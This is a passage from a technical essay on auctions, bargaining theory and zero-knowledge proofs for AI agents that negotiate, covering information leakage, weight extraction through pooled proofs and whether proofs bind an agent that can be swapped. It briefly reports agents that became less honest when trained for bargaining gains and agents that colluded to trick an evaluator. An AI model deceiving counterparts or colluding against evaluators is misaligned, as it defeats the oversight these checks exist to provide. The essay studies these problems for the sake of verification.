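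The fine needed depends on how likely very high bids are. If each buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 128, the best minimum price is 64, and a fine of 64 is enough. For some distributions, no fine is enough. Suppose the chance that a buyer's value exceeds *x* is 1/*x*, for every *x* above 1. An honest seller then earns 1 on average at any minimum price. Now suppose the fine is 10 for each hidden bid, and an auctioneer commits to fake bids of 90, 810 and 7,290. It reveals only the fake bids that the buyer has beaten, or, if the buyer has beaten none, reveals all three and makes no sale. It earns about 2.6 on average after fines. If the fine were higher, the auctioneer would choose higher fake bids.

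More recent work extends these methods. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) replaces the auctioneer's private messages with a channel that everyone can read, so the auctioneer can no longer show different bidders different lists. *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (2025) covers certain sales with several winners.

Secure computation that never shows the auctioneer the bids also prevents it from choosing which fake bids to reveal. The auctioneer could still submit fake bids, but it would have to do so without seeing the real ones, so they would work like a minimum price, which it could have set openly. Protocols that need most participants to be honest don't help here because, as Ferreira and Weinberg point out, an online auctioneer can create thousands of fake bidders.

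### Why secrecy does not make bargainers honest

A second-price auction rewards honesty because a rival's bid sets the price. But with one buyer and one seller, each party's own number can move the price. Suppose the two enter their numbers into a perfectly secure computation. If the buyer's number is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise, they learn only that there is no deal. Chatterjee and Samuelson's *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* analyses this rule and predicts that both will enter false numbers.

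Let each party believe that the other's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 128. In the equilibrium that *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983) is best known for, each party's number rises in a straight line with its limit:

- the seller asks for two-thirds of its limit plus 32;
- the buyer offers two-thirds of its limit plus 10.7.

The seller with a limit of 40 therefore asks for about 59. The buyer's offers are spread evenly between about 11 and 96. If the seller asks for 40, it makes a sale 66% of the time and gains 14 on average per sale, for an expected gain of 9.2. If it asks for 59, it sells only 44% of the time but gains 28 on average per sale, for an expected gain of 12.3. The buyer with a limit of 55 makes a similar calculation and offers about 47. The computation compares 47 with 59 and correctly outputs that there is no deal, although any price from 40 to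 55 would have suited both.

In this equilibrium the parties trade only if their true limits are at least 32 apart, a quarter of the range. They miss about 44% of the worthwhile deals. Those are the least valuable ones, so the parties still capture about 84% of the possible gains. (On a scale from 0 to 1, average gains are 9/64, compared with 1/6 if every worthwhile deal went ahead.)

Better cryptography would not raise the 84%, because each party shaded its number to get a better price, not out of fear that someone would read it. The agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* became less honest when their training rewarded bargaining gains, which is the same incentive.

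### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

A different pricing rule would not help either. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that, under certain conditions, no bargaining procedure can make every worthwhile trade happen. They also showed that no procedure does better than the 84% for the uniform beliefs above.

Their argument begins with the revelation principle. Take any bargaining procedure and the strategies the parties would use in it. A referee could ask both parties for their true limits, play those strategies on their behalf and announce the result. Neither would gain by lying to the referee, since that would be like lying to itself in the original procedure. It is therefore enough to study procedures in which honesty is each party's best response. For the split-the-difference rule, a circuit would take the true limits, do the shading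 itself, and refuse any deal in which the limits are less than 32 apart, so the parties would be honest but still miss the same deals.

Now suppose that an honest procedure makes every worthwhile trade happen. A buyer with a limit of 55 could pretend that its limit was 54. It would then get the item whenever a buyer at 54 would, which is 54 times in 128, on the same terms, and the item would be worth 1 more to it. So it will report honestly only if it expects to gain at least 54/128 more than the buyer at 54 does. Adding up these steps from 0 to 55 shows that this buyer must expect to gain at least about 12, and the average over all buyers must be at least 21.3. By the same reasoning, sellers must also gain at least 21.3 on average. But worthwhile trades create an average gain of only 21.3 for the buyer and seller combined, so the procedure would have to pay out at least twice what the trades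 create.

The theorem depends on several premises, and removing one can change the result.

- There is a single indivisible item. Core2Learn's *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* notes that the result can fail when the parties can trade any quantity.
- The two limits are independent, so a party's own limit tells it nothing about the other's. The textbook also cites work showing that correlated information matters.
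- Each limit can take any value in a continuous range, and the two ranges overlap. If a seller's limit could only be 1 or 4 and a buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 would allow every worthwhile trade.
- Both parties care only about their average gain in money. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that fully efficient trade is possible if the parties are sufficiently averse to risk, or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough.
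- Each party can refuse to take part after learning its own limit. Earlier economists had designed procedures without this right that achieved every worthwhile trade, but some participants could expect to lose by joining.
- Nobody outside the bargain adds money. In the example, an outsider could make full efficiency possible with a subsidy of 21.3 for each pair of traders.
- Neither party can prove its limit. Myerson and Satterthwaite leave this assumption implicit, but lecture notes from Ohio State University spell it out.

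According to the notes, ownership also matters. If each party owns half of the item and their values are uniform, they can make every worthwhile trade if whoever reports the higher value buys the other's half for a third of that reported value. A party that does not know whether it will buy or sell has much less reason to lie. Two agents with equal claims to something could use this rule, but it does not help when one of them clearly owns it.

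The parties can also give up some deals in exchange for simplicity. If they fix a price of 64 before either knows its limit, each only has to say yes or no, and neither can gain by lying. This captures 75% of the possible gains in the example, though parties with limits of 40 and 55 would miss their deal. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows that a fixed price loses at most half of the gains whenever the seller's median value is below the buyer's. But Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017), in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, found that the impossibility returns even with fixed prices if the parties trade several units or several kinds of goods.

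### What a certified limit changes

If both parties can prove their true limits, the theorem no longer applies. The circuit can accept only certified limits, here 40 and 55, and output a price of 47.5, so every worthwhile deal can happen.

Certifying one party's limit is enough for efficiency, but that party gets nothing. If only the buyer's limit is certified, the circuit can set the price at that limit whenever it is at least as high as the seller's number. The seller cannot change the price, so it has no reason to lie, and it sells at 55. The buyer cannot keep a share on average because, by the argument above, an uncertified seller must expect to gain 21.3 to be honest, which is the entire expected gain from trade. A buyer would agree to this rule only if it had no better option.

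In practice, a party may be able to certify only part of what determines its limit. A buyer might prove what a signed contract will pay it for the finished product, but not the deal's other benefits to it. If that leaves a range of possible limits, the parties face the same bargaining problem over a narrower range. Suppose certificates show that both limits lie between 32 and 64, and each party considers every value in that range equally likely for the other. Because the range is now 32 wide, a gap of 8 between the limits is enough for a trade. The seller asks for about 45, the buyer offers 50, and they trade at just under 48. The average loss from missed deals is a quarter of what it would be if limits ranged from 0 to 128.

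A narrower certificate can fully solve the problem if it separates the two ranges. If the seller proves its limit is at most 48 and the buyer proves its limit is at least 48, they can trade at 48 without further information.

All of this requires a certificate of the true limit. A proof about committed weights and instructions does not provide one, because the buyer's owner can still write 47 into the agent's instructions instead of 55.

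### Replacing a mediator

The revelation principle assumes a referee who keeps secrets and follows the rules even after learning both limits. Secure computation can replace this referee, and it can also replace mediators who advise players on how to act rather than set prices.

Suppose two agents claim the same resource, and each can press its claim or yield. If both press, each gets 0. If both yield, each gets 6. If only one presses, it gets 7 and the other gets 2. Without help, in the best equilibrium that treats the agents alike, each presses at random a third of the time and gets 4.67 on average. A mediator could do better by choosing with equal probability between "both yield", "only A presses" and "only B presses", and privately telling each agent only its own part. An agent told to press knows that the other will yield. An agent told to yield expects 4 if it obeys and 3.5 if it presses.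 Both therefore follow the advice, and each gets 5 on average.

Yevgeniy Dodis, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin showed in 2000 that two players can replace such a mediator with a cryptographic protocol, as long as neither has the computing power to break it. One way to do so uses encryption that lets someone add to a number without decrypting it:

1. A encrypts the three pairs of instructions with its own key, shuffles them and sends them to B.
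2. B picks a pair at random. It adds an encrypted 0 to A's instruction, so that A cannot recognise the ciphertext, and an encrypted secret number to its own. It returns both.
3. A decrypts the pair. It can read its own instruction, but B's looks random, and A sends that number to B.
4. B subtracts its secret number and reads its instruction.

Each agent would also have to prove in zero knowledge that it followed the steps. Otherwise A could encrypt "only A presses" three times.

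A learns its instruction first and could then quit. B can respond by pressing, which leaves A with at most 2, so A gains nothing by quitting if it expects this response. But if A presses too, both get 0, so A may doubt that B would take the risk. The protocol can provide the secrecy that the mediator provided, but the agents still need a credible threat against quitting.

A protocol that replaces a trusted mediator also gives players new moves, such as choosing when to send a message or hiding a signal in a supposedly random number. *Perfect Implementation of Normal-Form Mechanisms* (Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali, 2008) therefore sets a stricter standard, under which the protocol must preserve every strategic property of the original procedure and reveal nothing that the mediator would have kept private.

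Even a replacement that meets this standard can do only what an honest mediator without money could do. Such a mediator would miss some worthwhile deals between the buyer and seller. A broker willing to pay the two parties an average of 21.3 to take part could bring about all of them, but no protocol can supply that money.

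## What leaks when private questions are asked again and again

In a secure comparison, a seller learns only whether a buyer's limit is at least as high as the number the seller entered. If the seller can repeat the comparison with different numbers, it learns a little more each time, and a few answers can reveal the exact limit. Separately, when an agent proves its answers, the proofs can reveal something about its weights, whatever the answers are.

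### Seven answers that reveal a price limit

Suppose the buyer's limit is again 55 on a scale from 0 to 127. The seller ignores its own limit of 40 and enters the number that splits the remaining possibilities in half.

| The seller enters | Is the buyer's limit at least this high? | Limits still possible | Number of possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | No | 0 to 63 | 64 |
| 32 | Yes | 32 to 63 | 32 |
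| 48 | Yes | 48 to 63 | 16 |
| 56 | No | 48 to 55 | 8 |
| 52 | Yes | 52 to 55 | 4 |
| 54 | Yes | 54 or 55 | 2 |
| 55 | Yes | 55 | 1 |

Each of the seven comparisons was perfectly secret, but secure computation limits only what a run reveals beyond its answer, so several answers together can still reveal more than any one of them.

Each yes or no at best halves the possibilities, so *k* answers can distinguish at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> limits. A larger scale gives little protection, since twenty questions are enough to find a limit among a million possible prices. Similarly, an agent that will prove "at least this many out of 200" for any number the other side names reveals its exact test score in at most eight proofs.

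### Prices, refusals, aborts and delays

A price reveals more than a yes or no. Suppose a circuit outputs the midpoint of the two numbers, and the seller can still walk away after seeing it. The seller enters 0, gets a price of 27.5 and doubles it to find the buyer's limit of 55, learning from one question what would take seven yes-or-no questions. If the circuit rounded prices down to a multiple of 10, it would output 20, and the seller would learn only that the limit was between 40 and 59.

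Honest trades also leak information that matters if the parties trade again. A seller that entered its true limit of 40 and sold at 47.5 can work out that the buyer's limit was 55. If the buyer needs the same item next month, the seller can enter 55 and keep the whole gain from the trade.

The buyer can limit what leaks by refusing any question for which either answer would leave fewer than 16 possibilities. The seller can predict every refusal from the earlier answers, so it learns nothing from them. Under this rule, a buyer with a limit of 55 would stop after the third question in the table, with 48 to 63 still possible. If the buyer instead refused only when the truthful answer would leave fewer than 16 possibilities, its refusals could leak information. Suppose a seller asks a buyer with a limit of 123 whether its limit is at least 120. A yes would leave only eight possibilities, so the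 buyer refuses. But a buyer with a limit below 120 would have answered no, so the seller learns from the refusal that the limit is at least 120.

A buyer who stops partway through a garbled-circuit comparison can reveal one of its binary digits to the seller. The buyer uses oblivious transfer to get a label for each digit. A dishonest seller could supply a valid label for 0 and a meaningless one for 1 at the 32s place. The buyer can then evaluate the circuit only if its digit there is 0, so the seller learns the digit from whether the buyer stops. To prevent this, the buyer can split each digit into 40 random bits whose XOR equals the digit. One bad label then makes the buyer stop half the time, whatever the digit is. Even if the seller spoils one label for each of the 40 bits, the digit changes the chance of stopping by only about one in 550 billion. The XOR gates that recombine the bits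 need no tables, but the buyer now needs 280 oblivious transfers instead of seven.

Delays can reveal how close two numbers are. A program that compares binary digits from the highest down and stops at the first difference takes one step to compare 55 with 64 but seven to compare 55 with 54. Garbled circuits avoid this leak because they always process every digit. A language-model agent may leak the same information if it reasons longer about offers close to its limit. To prevent this, it would have to send each reply at a fixed time after the offer.

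### When counterparts pool their answers

A buyer that allows each seller only one question is still exposed if seven sellers work together. If they take turns and share each answer before choosing the next question, they find the limit of 55 in seven questions, just as a single seller could. If they all ask at once, they can ask about 16, 32, 48, 64, 80, 96 and 112, which narrows the limit to the 16 values from 48 to 63. The seven sellers may also be one company using seven accounts.

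Pooling works only if the sellers know that they are dealing with the same buyer and the same limit. A reused commitment can reveal this, because two sellers that receive the same digest know that it commits to the same number. The buyer should therefore make a new commitment to its limit for each seller, with a new random string. It can't easily do the same for its weights if an evaluator has published test results for a particular digest, because that digest ties the agent to those results.

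Sharing proofs between clients also leaks information. Proving several of Sable's sequences together saves time, but Solberg warns that the verifier of such a batch needs to see every prompt and reply in it. If a buyer saved money by proving its answers to four sellers in one batch, each seller would see what the other three had asked.

### Limits on questions and committed numbers

The simplest defence is a cap on the number of questions. With a cap of three, a seller that halves the range each time is still left with 16 possible limits. But a cap for each seller does not stop sellers from pooling their answers, and a shared cap lets one hostile seller use up everyone's questions. Caps also turn away honest sellers who need to check again because their costs have changed.

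The agent also has to keep a reliable count. If someone restores its server from a copy saved before the first question, the count returns to zero. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a working proposal, not an adopted standard), covers this danger for sensitive model information such as weights. It describes an enforcement layer meant to work alongside ordinary quotas and guard against excessive, replayed and rolled-back extraction.

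Another defence is the comparison described earlier that accepts only committed numbers. The seller could run it a hundred times and would get the same answer each time, that 55 is at least 40. This works only if both parties commit to their numbers. If only the buyer commits, the seller can still enter seven different numbers and gets more reliable answers than before, because the buyer can no longer enter a false number to mislead the seller.

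A buyer that commits to a fixed limit has a problem when its true limit changes. If another supplier offers the item for 50, the buyer's limit falls from 55 to 50. A buyer that keeps its old commitment may overpay. If it makes a new one, a seller that enters 52 before and after the change gets a yes and then a no, and learns that the old limit was at least 52 and the new one is below 52.

### Adding noise

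The buyer can also answer falsely some of the time, at random. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006 to protect people whose records are in a database, measures how much a noisy answer can reveal. A randomised procedure *M* is *ε*-differentially private if, for any two secrets *v* and *w* that it should protect against each other, and any set *S* of outputs,

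Pr[*M*(*v*) is in *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> × Pr[*M*(*w*) is in *S*].

For a database, *v* and *w* are two versions of the database that differ in one person's record. Here they are any two limits the buyer might have. If *ε* is 0, the output reveals nothing about the limit. If *ε* is 0.5, no output can be more than 1.65 times as likely under one limit as under another.

For a yes-or-no question, the buyer can achieve this by telling the truth with probability *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>/(1 + *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>) and giving the opposite answer otherwise. With *ε* at 0.5, the buyer tells the truth 62% of the time and gives the opposite answer 38% of the time, which is the ratio of 1.65 that the definition allows.

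Composition theorems bound the total leakage from several questions. Under basic composition, the *ε* values add, so seven questions at 0.5 total 3.5. Some sequence of seven answers could then be up to 33 times as likely under one limit as under another. The seller's halving method ends at 55 only if all seven answers are true, which happens 3.6% of the time. A blind guess would be right 0.8% of the time.

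Advanced composition gives a smaller total when there are many questions with a small *ε* each. It allows a small extra probability *δ*, which is added to the right-hand side of the definition. For *k* questions, the total is

*ε*√(2*k* ln(1/*δ*)) + *kε*(*e*<sup>*ε*</sup> − 1).

With 1,000 questions at 0.01 each and *δ* at one in a million, the formula gives about 1.8, compared with 10 under basic composition. For the buyer's seven questions at 0.5 each, it gives 9.2, which is worse than the 3.5 under basic composition. At that level of noise and the same *δ*, advanced composition gives a smaller total only above about 224 questions.

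The noise also misleads honest sellers, who need only one correct answer.

| Chance that each answer is true | *ε* per question | Total for seven questions | Chance that seven questions end at 55 | Chance that one honest question gets a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.6% | 38% |
| 75% | 1.1 | 7.7 | 13% | 25% |
| 95% | 2.9 | 20.6 | 70% | 5% |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | 100% | 0% |

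If a buyer's noisy answers are reliable enough to bargain on, they give little protection against a seller who asks seven questions. An answer that is right 62% of the time is close to useless on its own, but if the seller asks the same question 101 times and each answer has fresh noise, the majority answer is right more than 99% of the time. The buyer can prevent this by storing its first answer and repeating it, but the seller can still ask about neighbouring values, such as 54, 55 and 56, and combine the results.

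A better method is to add noise once, to the limit itself, and then answer every question from the noisy number. Suppose the buyer draws its noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero, with an average size of 10. For two limits that are 10 apart, any noisy number is then at most 2.7 times as likely under one as under the other. If the limit is 55 and the noise is −6, the buyer commits to 49. Seven questions will reveal the 49, and further questions will reveal nothing more. But the error is permanent, so a seller with a limit of 52 will always hear that no deal is possible, though any price from 52 to 55 would suit both. If the noise had been +6, a seller with a limit of 58 would hear that a deal was possible and find out only by bargaining that it wasn't.

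### Proving an answer that may be false

A prover that adds noise to its answers can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it followed the rule for adding noise, even though it can't prove a false answer.

In the dispute over a prize of 100, suppose A's report of whether it is strong must be true 75% of the time. A commits to a secret number from 0 to 9,999, and B then announces a number in the same range. By agreement, A must reverse its answer if the sum, modulo 10,000, is below 2,500. A announces its answer and proves in zero knowledge that it follows from A's committed weights, A's secret number and B's number. As with the draw of test tasks, neither side can control the sum, but here B never sees A's number, so it cannot tell whether A reversed the answer. B must treat a failure to reply as a no, because otherwise A could withdraw whenever the sum went against it.

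The proof shows B only that the answer is true with a known probability, which may not be enough to change B's offer. B starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that A is strong. If answers are true 62% of the time, a yes raises this to 41%. B offers 60 only when it thinks A is more likely to be strong than weak, so it still offers 40, and the two sides still fight 30% of the time even though A has given up some privacy.

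B acts on a yes only if answers are true more than 70% of the time (an *ε* above about 0.85). At 75%, a yes raises the chance that A is strong to 56%, and B offers 60. Fights then happen only when a strong agent's answer comes out as no, which is 7.5% of cases. The noise removes most of B's gain, because B also pays 60 to weak agents whose answer comes out as yes. B's average payoff is 49, compared with 48 with no proof and 54 with an exact one.

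### Making each question count

A seller can search for the buyer's limit only because its questions don't commit it to a sale. The parties can change that by making every question a binding offer, so that a seller that enters 32 must sell at 32 if the answer is yes. A seller whose own limit is 40 would lose money on that sale, so it cannot safely ask the second question in the table. It might instead offer 64, then 56, then 48, and sell at 48 having learned only that the buyer's limit is between 48 and 55. But a buyer who expects the price to keep falling has a reason to say no to 48 as well.

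Alternatively, the parties can run a single computation that sets the price or ends the negotiation. This reveals the least because there is only one result, but that result can be "no deal" even when a deal would have suited both parties. Under the split-the-difference rule, for example, this happens to the buyer at 55 and the seller at 40. Each then has reason to suggest another try, and if they expect to get one, they have less reason to make their best offer in the first round. The parties therefore need a way to rule out a second round, such as deposits that they forfeit if they reopen the negotiation.

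### Proofs that wear out a commitment

Proofs can leak private information even if every answer is harmless. Sable's proofs, which are not zero-knowledge, can do this quickly. Sable arranges the weights in columns of up to 2<sup>23</sup> numbers (about 8 million) and encodes each column as 2<sup>24</sup> numbers, using the error-correcting code described earlier. Any half of the encoded numbers are enough to recover the column, just as any two of the three sugar-beet servers could recover a farmer's quantity.

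Each proof opens the column at 153 random places and shows four encoded numbers at each. There are 2<sup>22</sup> such places, so by Solberg's calculation, a client that has collected *T* proofs will on average hold this fraction of the encoded column:

1 − *e*<sup>−153*T*/2<sup>22</sup></sup>.

The fraction is 3.6% after 1,000 proofs and 31% after 10,000. It reaches one half after about 19,000 proofs (*T* = 2<sup>22</sup> × ln 2 / 153), and the client can then solve for every weight with linear algebra. Making these proofs would cost about $1,200 at 6.4 cents each, and the owner of the weights would normally pay.

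Limiting the number of proofs for each client would not help much, because clients can pool their proofs too. Proofs of different statements open different random places, so 19 clients with 1,000 proofs each could together learn as much as one client with 19,000. Repeating a question exactly does not help them if the model always picks its most likely word, because the proof is then the same every time and the prover can resend the old one. But changing one word of the question produces a new proof that opens new places.

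Masking the messages within each proof does not prevent leakage by itself because, as Song explains, the verifier has to read some of the encoded weights, and these stay the same from proof to proof. FlashProve therefore mixes randomness into the weights before committing to them. According to Solberg, that randomness lasts for at most 688,127 batches of proofs. At 24 requests per batch, this matches Help Net Security's figure of roughly 16 million requests. One H100 would take nearly five years to reach the limit, but 1,000 of them would take less than two days. An agent that put only one answer in each batch would get 688,127 answers from a commitment.

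FlashProve-Next, Song's system, avoids a limit on the number of questions by never showing the encoded weights to the client. The prover checks them against the commitment inside the proof, and the client sees only that the check succeeded. This takes more work and storage. The encoded weights take about 32 bytes per weight, or 64 with the extra data for rounding margins, so a model with 32.5 billion weights would need about one to two terabytes. The provider also has to prove once per model that the commitment is well formed, which took about an hour on a consumer graphics card for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

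Masks protect the weights only if the prover never uses one twice. In the earlier example modulo 101, the prover hid its quadratic *h* by adding a random mask *m* and sending *m* + 4*h*. Suppose its server crashes, restarts from a saved copy, and uses the same *m* again with a multiplier of 9 instead of 4. The verifier now has 38 + 12*t* + 8*t*² and 61 + 11*t* + 85*t*². It subtracts the first from the second to get 5*h*, then divides by 5 to recover *h*. Song therefore requires the prover to erase each mask after use and never restore one from a saved copy.

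### When no proof arrives

A missing proof can also leak information. Zero knowledge requires that the verifier could have imitated the whole exchange without the prover, including whether a proof arrives. Song applies this to providers that run a model in floating point but prove an integer version of it. When the two versions choose different words, even an honest provider has no valid proof to send. Whether this happens depends on numbers inside the model that the proof is supposed to hide.

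Even if only one reply in 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) fails for this reason, a client that sends that many requests has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. No imitation could reproduce those failures without knowing the hidden numbers, so the system is not strictly zero-knowledge. To learn more about the network, a client might also search for prompts that fail more often.

Serving the integer version removes the mismatch but not every failure. Sable's prover has to abort if a number grows too large for its format. Solberg notes that with a public model, a client can run the calculation and confirm that the number was too large. If the weights are secret, the client can't check this and has to decide whether to believe a refusal.

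Song's answer is to allow margins of error wide enough that every honest run passes, so that no failure depends on hidden numbers. This works only if the provider's software rounds as accurately as the provider has promised. In one of Song's tests, a default setting in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, made the rounding less accurate than promised and put 2,268 of 3,024 checked rows outside their margins, by a factor of up to 31. All of the failing rows came from two of the matrix products that a small Qwen model computes while reading its prompt.

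The provider cannot hide such a failure by announcing an outage. If a client's prompt causes the failure, the announcement reveals the same information as the missing proof. An outage is safe only if the decision to declare it does not depend on anything secret, as with a scheduled shutdown or a software bug that engineers find in offline tests. In Song's design, the provider therefore responds to an unrecoverable crash by declaring an outage for a whole group of customers, never by failing an individual request. After a numerical failure, it discloses the fault and changes the configuration, which limits the leak but does not undo it.

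The design also releases every proof at a fixed size and a fixed deadline, even if it is ready earlier. Replies are not numbered in sequence, because a client could compare two numbers and see how busy the provider had been with other customers. The drawback is that every client waits as long as the slowest proof is expected to take.

In a negotiation, a missing proof may reveal more about the price a buyer would accept than about its model's weights. If a buyer's agent proves that it answers "no" to 105, 90 and 70, then sends no proof for 55, the seller has good reason to stop lowering the price. The buyer can avoid this by choosing a statement it can prove whatever the answer is, such as "this commitment contains my model's answer to your question". It then sends a proof every time, and the parties use a secure comparison to decide how much of the answer the seller learns.

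## Whether a proof about weights binds an agent that can change

A buyer can prove that its committed weights and instructions produce the answer "no" to a price of 105, then load a different model and pay 110. The proof remains valid because it concerns only the weights behind one digest, and any change to those weights would produce a different digest. But the agent dealing with the seller can change in seconds, and the proof doesn't tie that agent to the digest.

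The proof does not show who has the weights. In the dispute over a prize of 100, suppose A is weak but has a friend with a strong model. The friend commits to its own weights, A forwards B's fresh test tasks to the friend, and the friend makes the proof. A hands the proof to B, and every check succeeds. Adding A's name to the statement would not help, because the friend could add it too. B learns that a strong model exists, but not that A can use it in a fight.

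### From the weights to the agent

Before B can treat a fact about committed weights as a fact about the agent it faces, four more things must be true:

1. The system that acts runs those weights, including any add-on loaded on top of them.
2. Its instructions, tools, memory and helpers are the ones that the proof covers.
3. Its owner does not retrain or replace the model between the proof and the action.
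4. Its owner does not act through another copy, another model or a person instead.

Companies have a commercial reason to break the first condition. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* notes that a provider may quietly serve a smaller or more heavily compressed model than it advertises, and that a fine-tuning service may skip some of a customer's data. Customers can look for such substitutions without a zero-knowledge proof, for example by comparing fingerprints of a model's internal values, but this gives only statistical evidence. They can also send the same request to several providers and have a referee settle any disagreement, which works if at least one provider is honest. This second method does not suit an agent with secret weights, because the other providers would need a copy.

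The second condition matters because a model with a web browser, a program runner and 20 helpers may complete tasks that it would fail alone. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) cites reports on incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. A test of one agent alone would not have measured what the group could do.

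The fourth condition is the hardest to establish. A can prove many things about the model behind its digest, but no proof about that model can show that A has no other model.

### How different facts age

How much these conditions matter depends on the fact being proved. If A has proved that its model solves at least 160 of 200 tasks, B has little reason to worry that A will secretly switch to a weaker model, because A wants to win. A can also keep the old weights after an upgrade and use whichever model is better. B has more reason to worry if A has proved an upper limit on capability, because A gains by switching to a stronger model, and a single upgrade can make the limit irrelevant.

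| What A proved | What can make it out of date |
|---|---|
| The model solves at least 160 of 200 tasks | A loses the weights or the chips to run them, or the tasks stop resembling the fight |
| The model cannot do a task, even after agreed fine-tuning | Any upgrade, better tools or a second model |
| The developer did not train the model on B's documents | The next round of training |
| The buyer's instructions set a limit of 100 | The next instruction |
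| The buyer holds a signed offer of 95 or less | The offer's expiry date, which the proof can include |

A proof of minimum capability can also go out of date. Further training sometimes makes a model worse at what it could do before, as in the published results on biomedical text. If A relies on a rented model, it keeps that capability only as long as the rental lasts. B may also improve, so that A still solves 160 tasks but no longer wins 70% of fights.

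A reservation value can change faster still, because a buying agent's owner can raise its limit from 100 to 120 with one sentence. A proof of that limit is therefore useful for the current deal but gives little information about the limit in next month's deal.

### A proof with every action

One remedy is for B to require a proof with every message and ignore any message without one. Each proof covers the digests of the weights and the instructions, the conversation so far and the new message. If A switches to another model, it can no longer produce valid proofs for the old digest. If A's owner edits the instructions, their digest changes, so B knows that they were edited but can't see how. At Sable's speed and price, proving 20 messages of 4,096 tokens each, including the conversation the model reads, would take about half an hour of chip time and cost about $1.30.

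This works in a negotiation because B can refuse to deal with anyone who does not send proofs. A buyer can still offer to pay 110 through an unproved model, but the seller need not accept.

Suppose A and B have agreed a truce, and A's agent sends a proof with every message it writes. B can refuse messages that arrive without a proof, but A can still use a different model to break into B's computers, and B will find out only afterwards, if at all.

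### A chain of proofs for each update

If A retrains its model, it can prove how it got from the old weights to the new ones. Most work on this uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on while leaving the original weights unchanged. For a matrix of 5,120 by 5,120 weights, about 26 million numbers, a rank-8 add-on is two thin matrices with about 82,000 numbers in total.

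The proof of one training step covers three calculations. In the forward pass, the model processes some training examples. The backward pass calculates how to change each number in the add-on to reduce the model's errors, and the update makes those changes. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes proofs of all three that hide the weights and the data, and reports tests on models with up to 13 billion weights.

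*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* links such steps into a chain. Each step's proof includes the digests of the weights before and after the step, and the next proof's starting digest must match the ending digest of the one before. Further proofs combine these into one file of about 4 MB, which B can check in about 0.18 seconds.

| System | Base model | Time to prove one step | 10,000 steps, one after another |
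|---|---|---|---|
| zkLoRA | 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds on one A100 | 14 to 29 days |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Size not reported | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds on a server with two to four chips | 1.9 to 3.6 days, plus 8.7 minutes to combine the proofs |

The zkLoRA timings come from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, which shares an author with zkLoRA and calls it by its later name, VeriLoRA. Proving a training step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it, so 20 to 40 minutes of fine-tuning could need two to four weeks of proving on one chip.

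The faster figures are harder to interpret. Each step in those tests processed 64 examples padded to 2,048 tokens, or about 131,000 tokens. Even with four chips running at Sable's speed, proving just the forward passes in 16.8 seconds would require a model with at most about a billion weights. So the base model was probably small, or the proofs cover less work than a full training step. Either way, the figures are a poor guide to proving times for larger models.

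A chain of updates shows where the new weights came from, but not whether they still pass the test the old ones passed. If B cares only about the score, A should take the test again. At $2.50 an hour, proving 10,000 zkLoRA steps would cost about $850 to $1,730, while a 500-task test with Sable costs $32. The chain is more useful when the agreement concerns training itself, such as a promise to use only approved data. Even then, a developer that later removes the influence of some training data must update or withdraw the old proofs.

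The chain also cannot show that A made no other changes. A could copy the model before the first step, train the copy on hacking tasks, and publish only the branch without that training. A public register with one current digest per agent would stop A from presenting different models as current to different counterparts, but a private copy would not appear in it.

### Expiry dates, fresh challenges and deposits

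B can also treat a proof as out of date after a fixed period and ask for a new one. If the digest has not changed, B can usually skip the full test and send a question that contains a new random number, and A can prove the committed model's answer. A could not have prepared that proof in advance, so someone working with A must still have the weights. With Sable, this costs about 6 cents, compared with $32 for repeating the full test.

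Repeated tests can also mislead B. Suppose a model's true success rate is 80%, and it must solve at least 150 of 200 fresh tasks each month. It passes each monthly test about 97% of the time, but has about a one in three chance of failing at least once in a year. With 800 tasks and a pass mark of 600, that chance falls below 1%.

A fresh challenge does little against a deliberate switch, because A can answer B's question with the old model and act a second later with a new one. B can narrow this gap by making the challenge part of the action. For example, a buyer's acceptance might count only with a proof that includes the seller's latest random number. As with a proof on every message, this works only for actions that the other side can refuse.

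Where B can't refuse the action, a deposit can make cheating unprofitable. In the earlier example, inspectors who confirmed A's strength would also learn its weak point, and A feared that B would attack there. Suppose the attack would gain B 10. If everyone would notice an attack, B can reassure A with a deposit above 10 that it forfeits if it attacks. If only half of such attacks were detected and B kept the gain either way, the deposit would have to exceed 20.

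Someone must hold the deposit and decide whether a breach occurred. Proofs and signatures help when a breach leaves a record. For example, a seller can show an arbitrator a signed order for 110 and a proof that the buyer's committed limit was 100. Secretly replacing A's model leaves no such record, so B may never have grounds to claim the deposit.

With attested hardware, a chip signs a statement identifying the program and weights it has loaded, so B can check what the machine is running now if B trusts the hardware. But the statement covers only that machine, and A may have others.

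### When the program on show is the program that runs

Game theorists have studied what players could achieve if the program that others inspect were guaranteed to be the program that acts. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes two players who each give a program to a shared computer. Each program can read the other's code before choosing an action.

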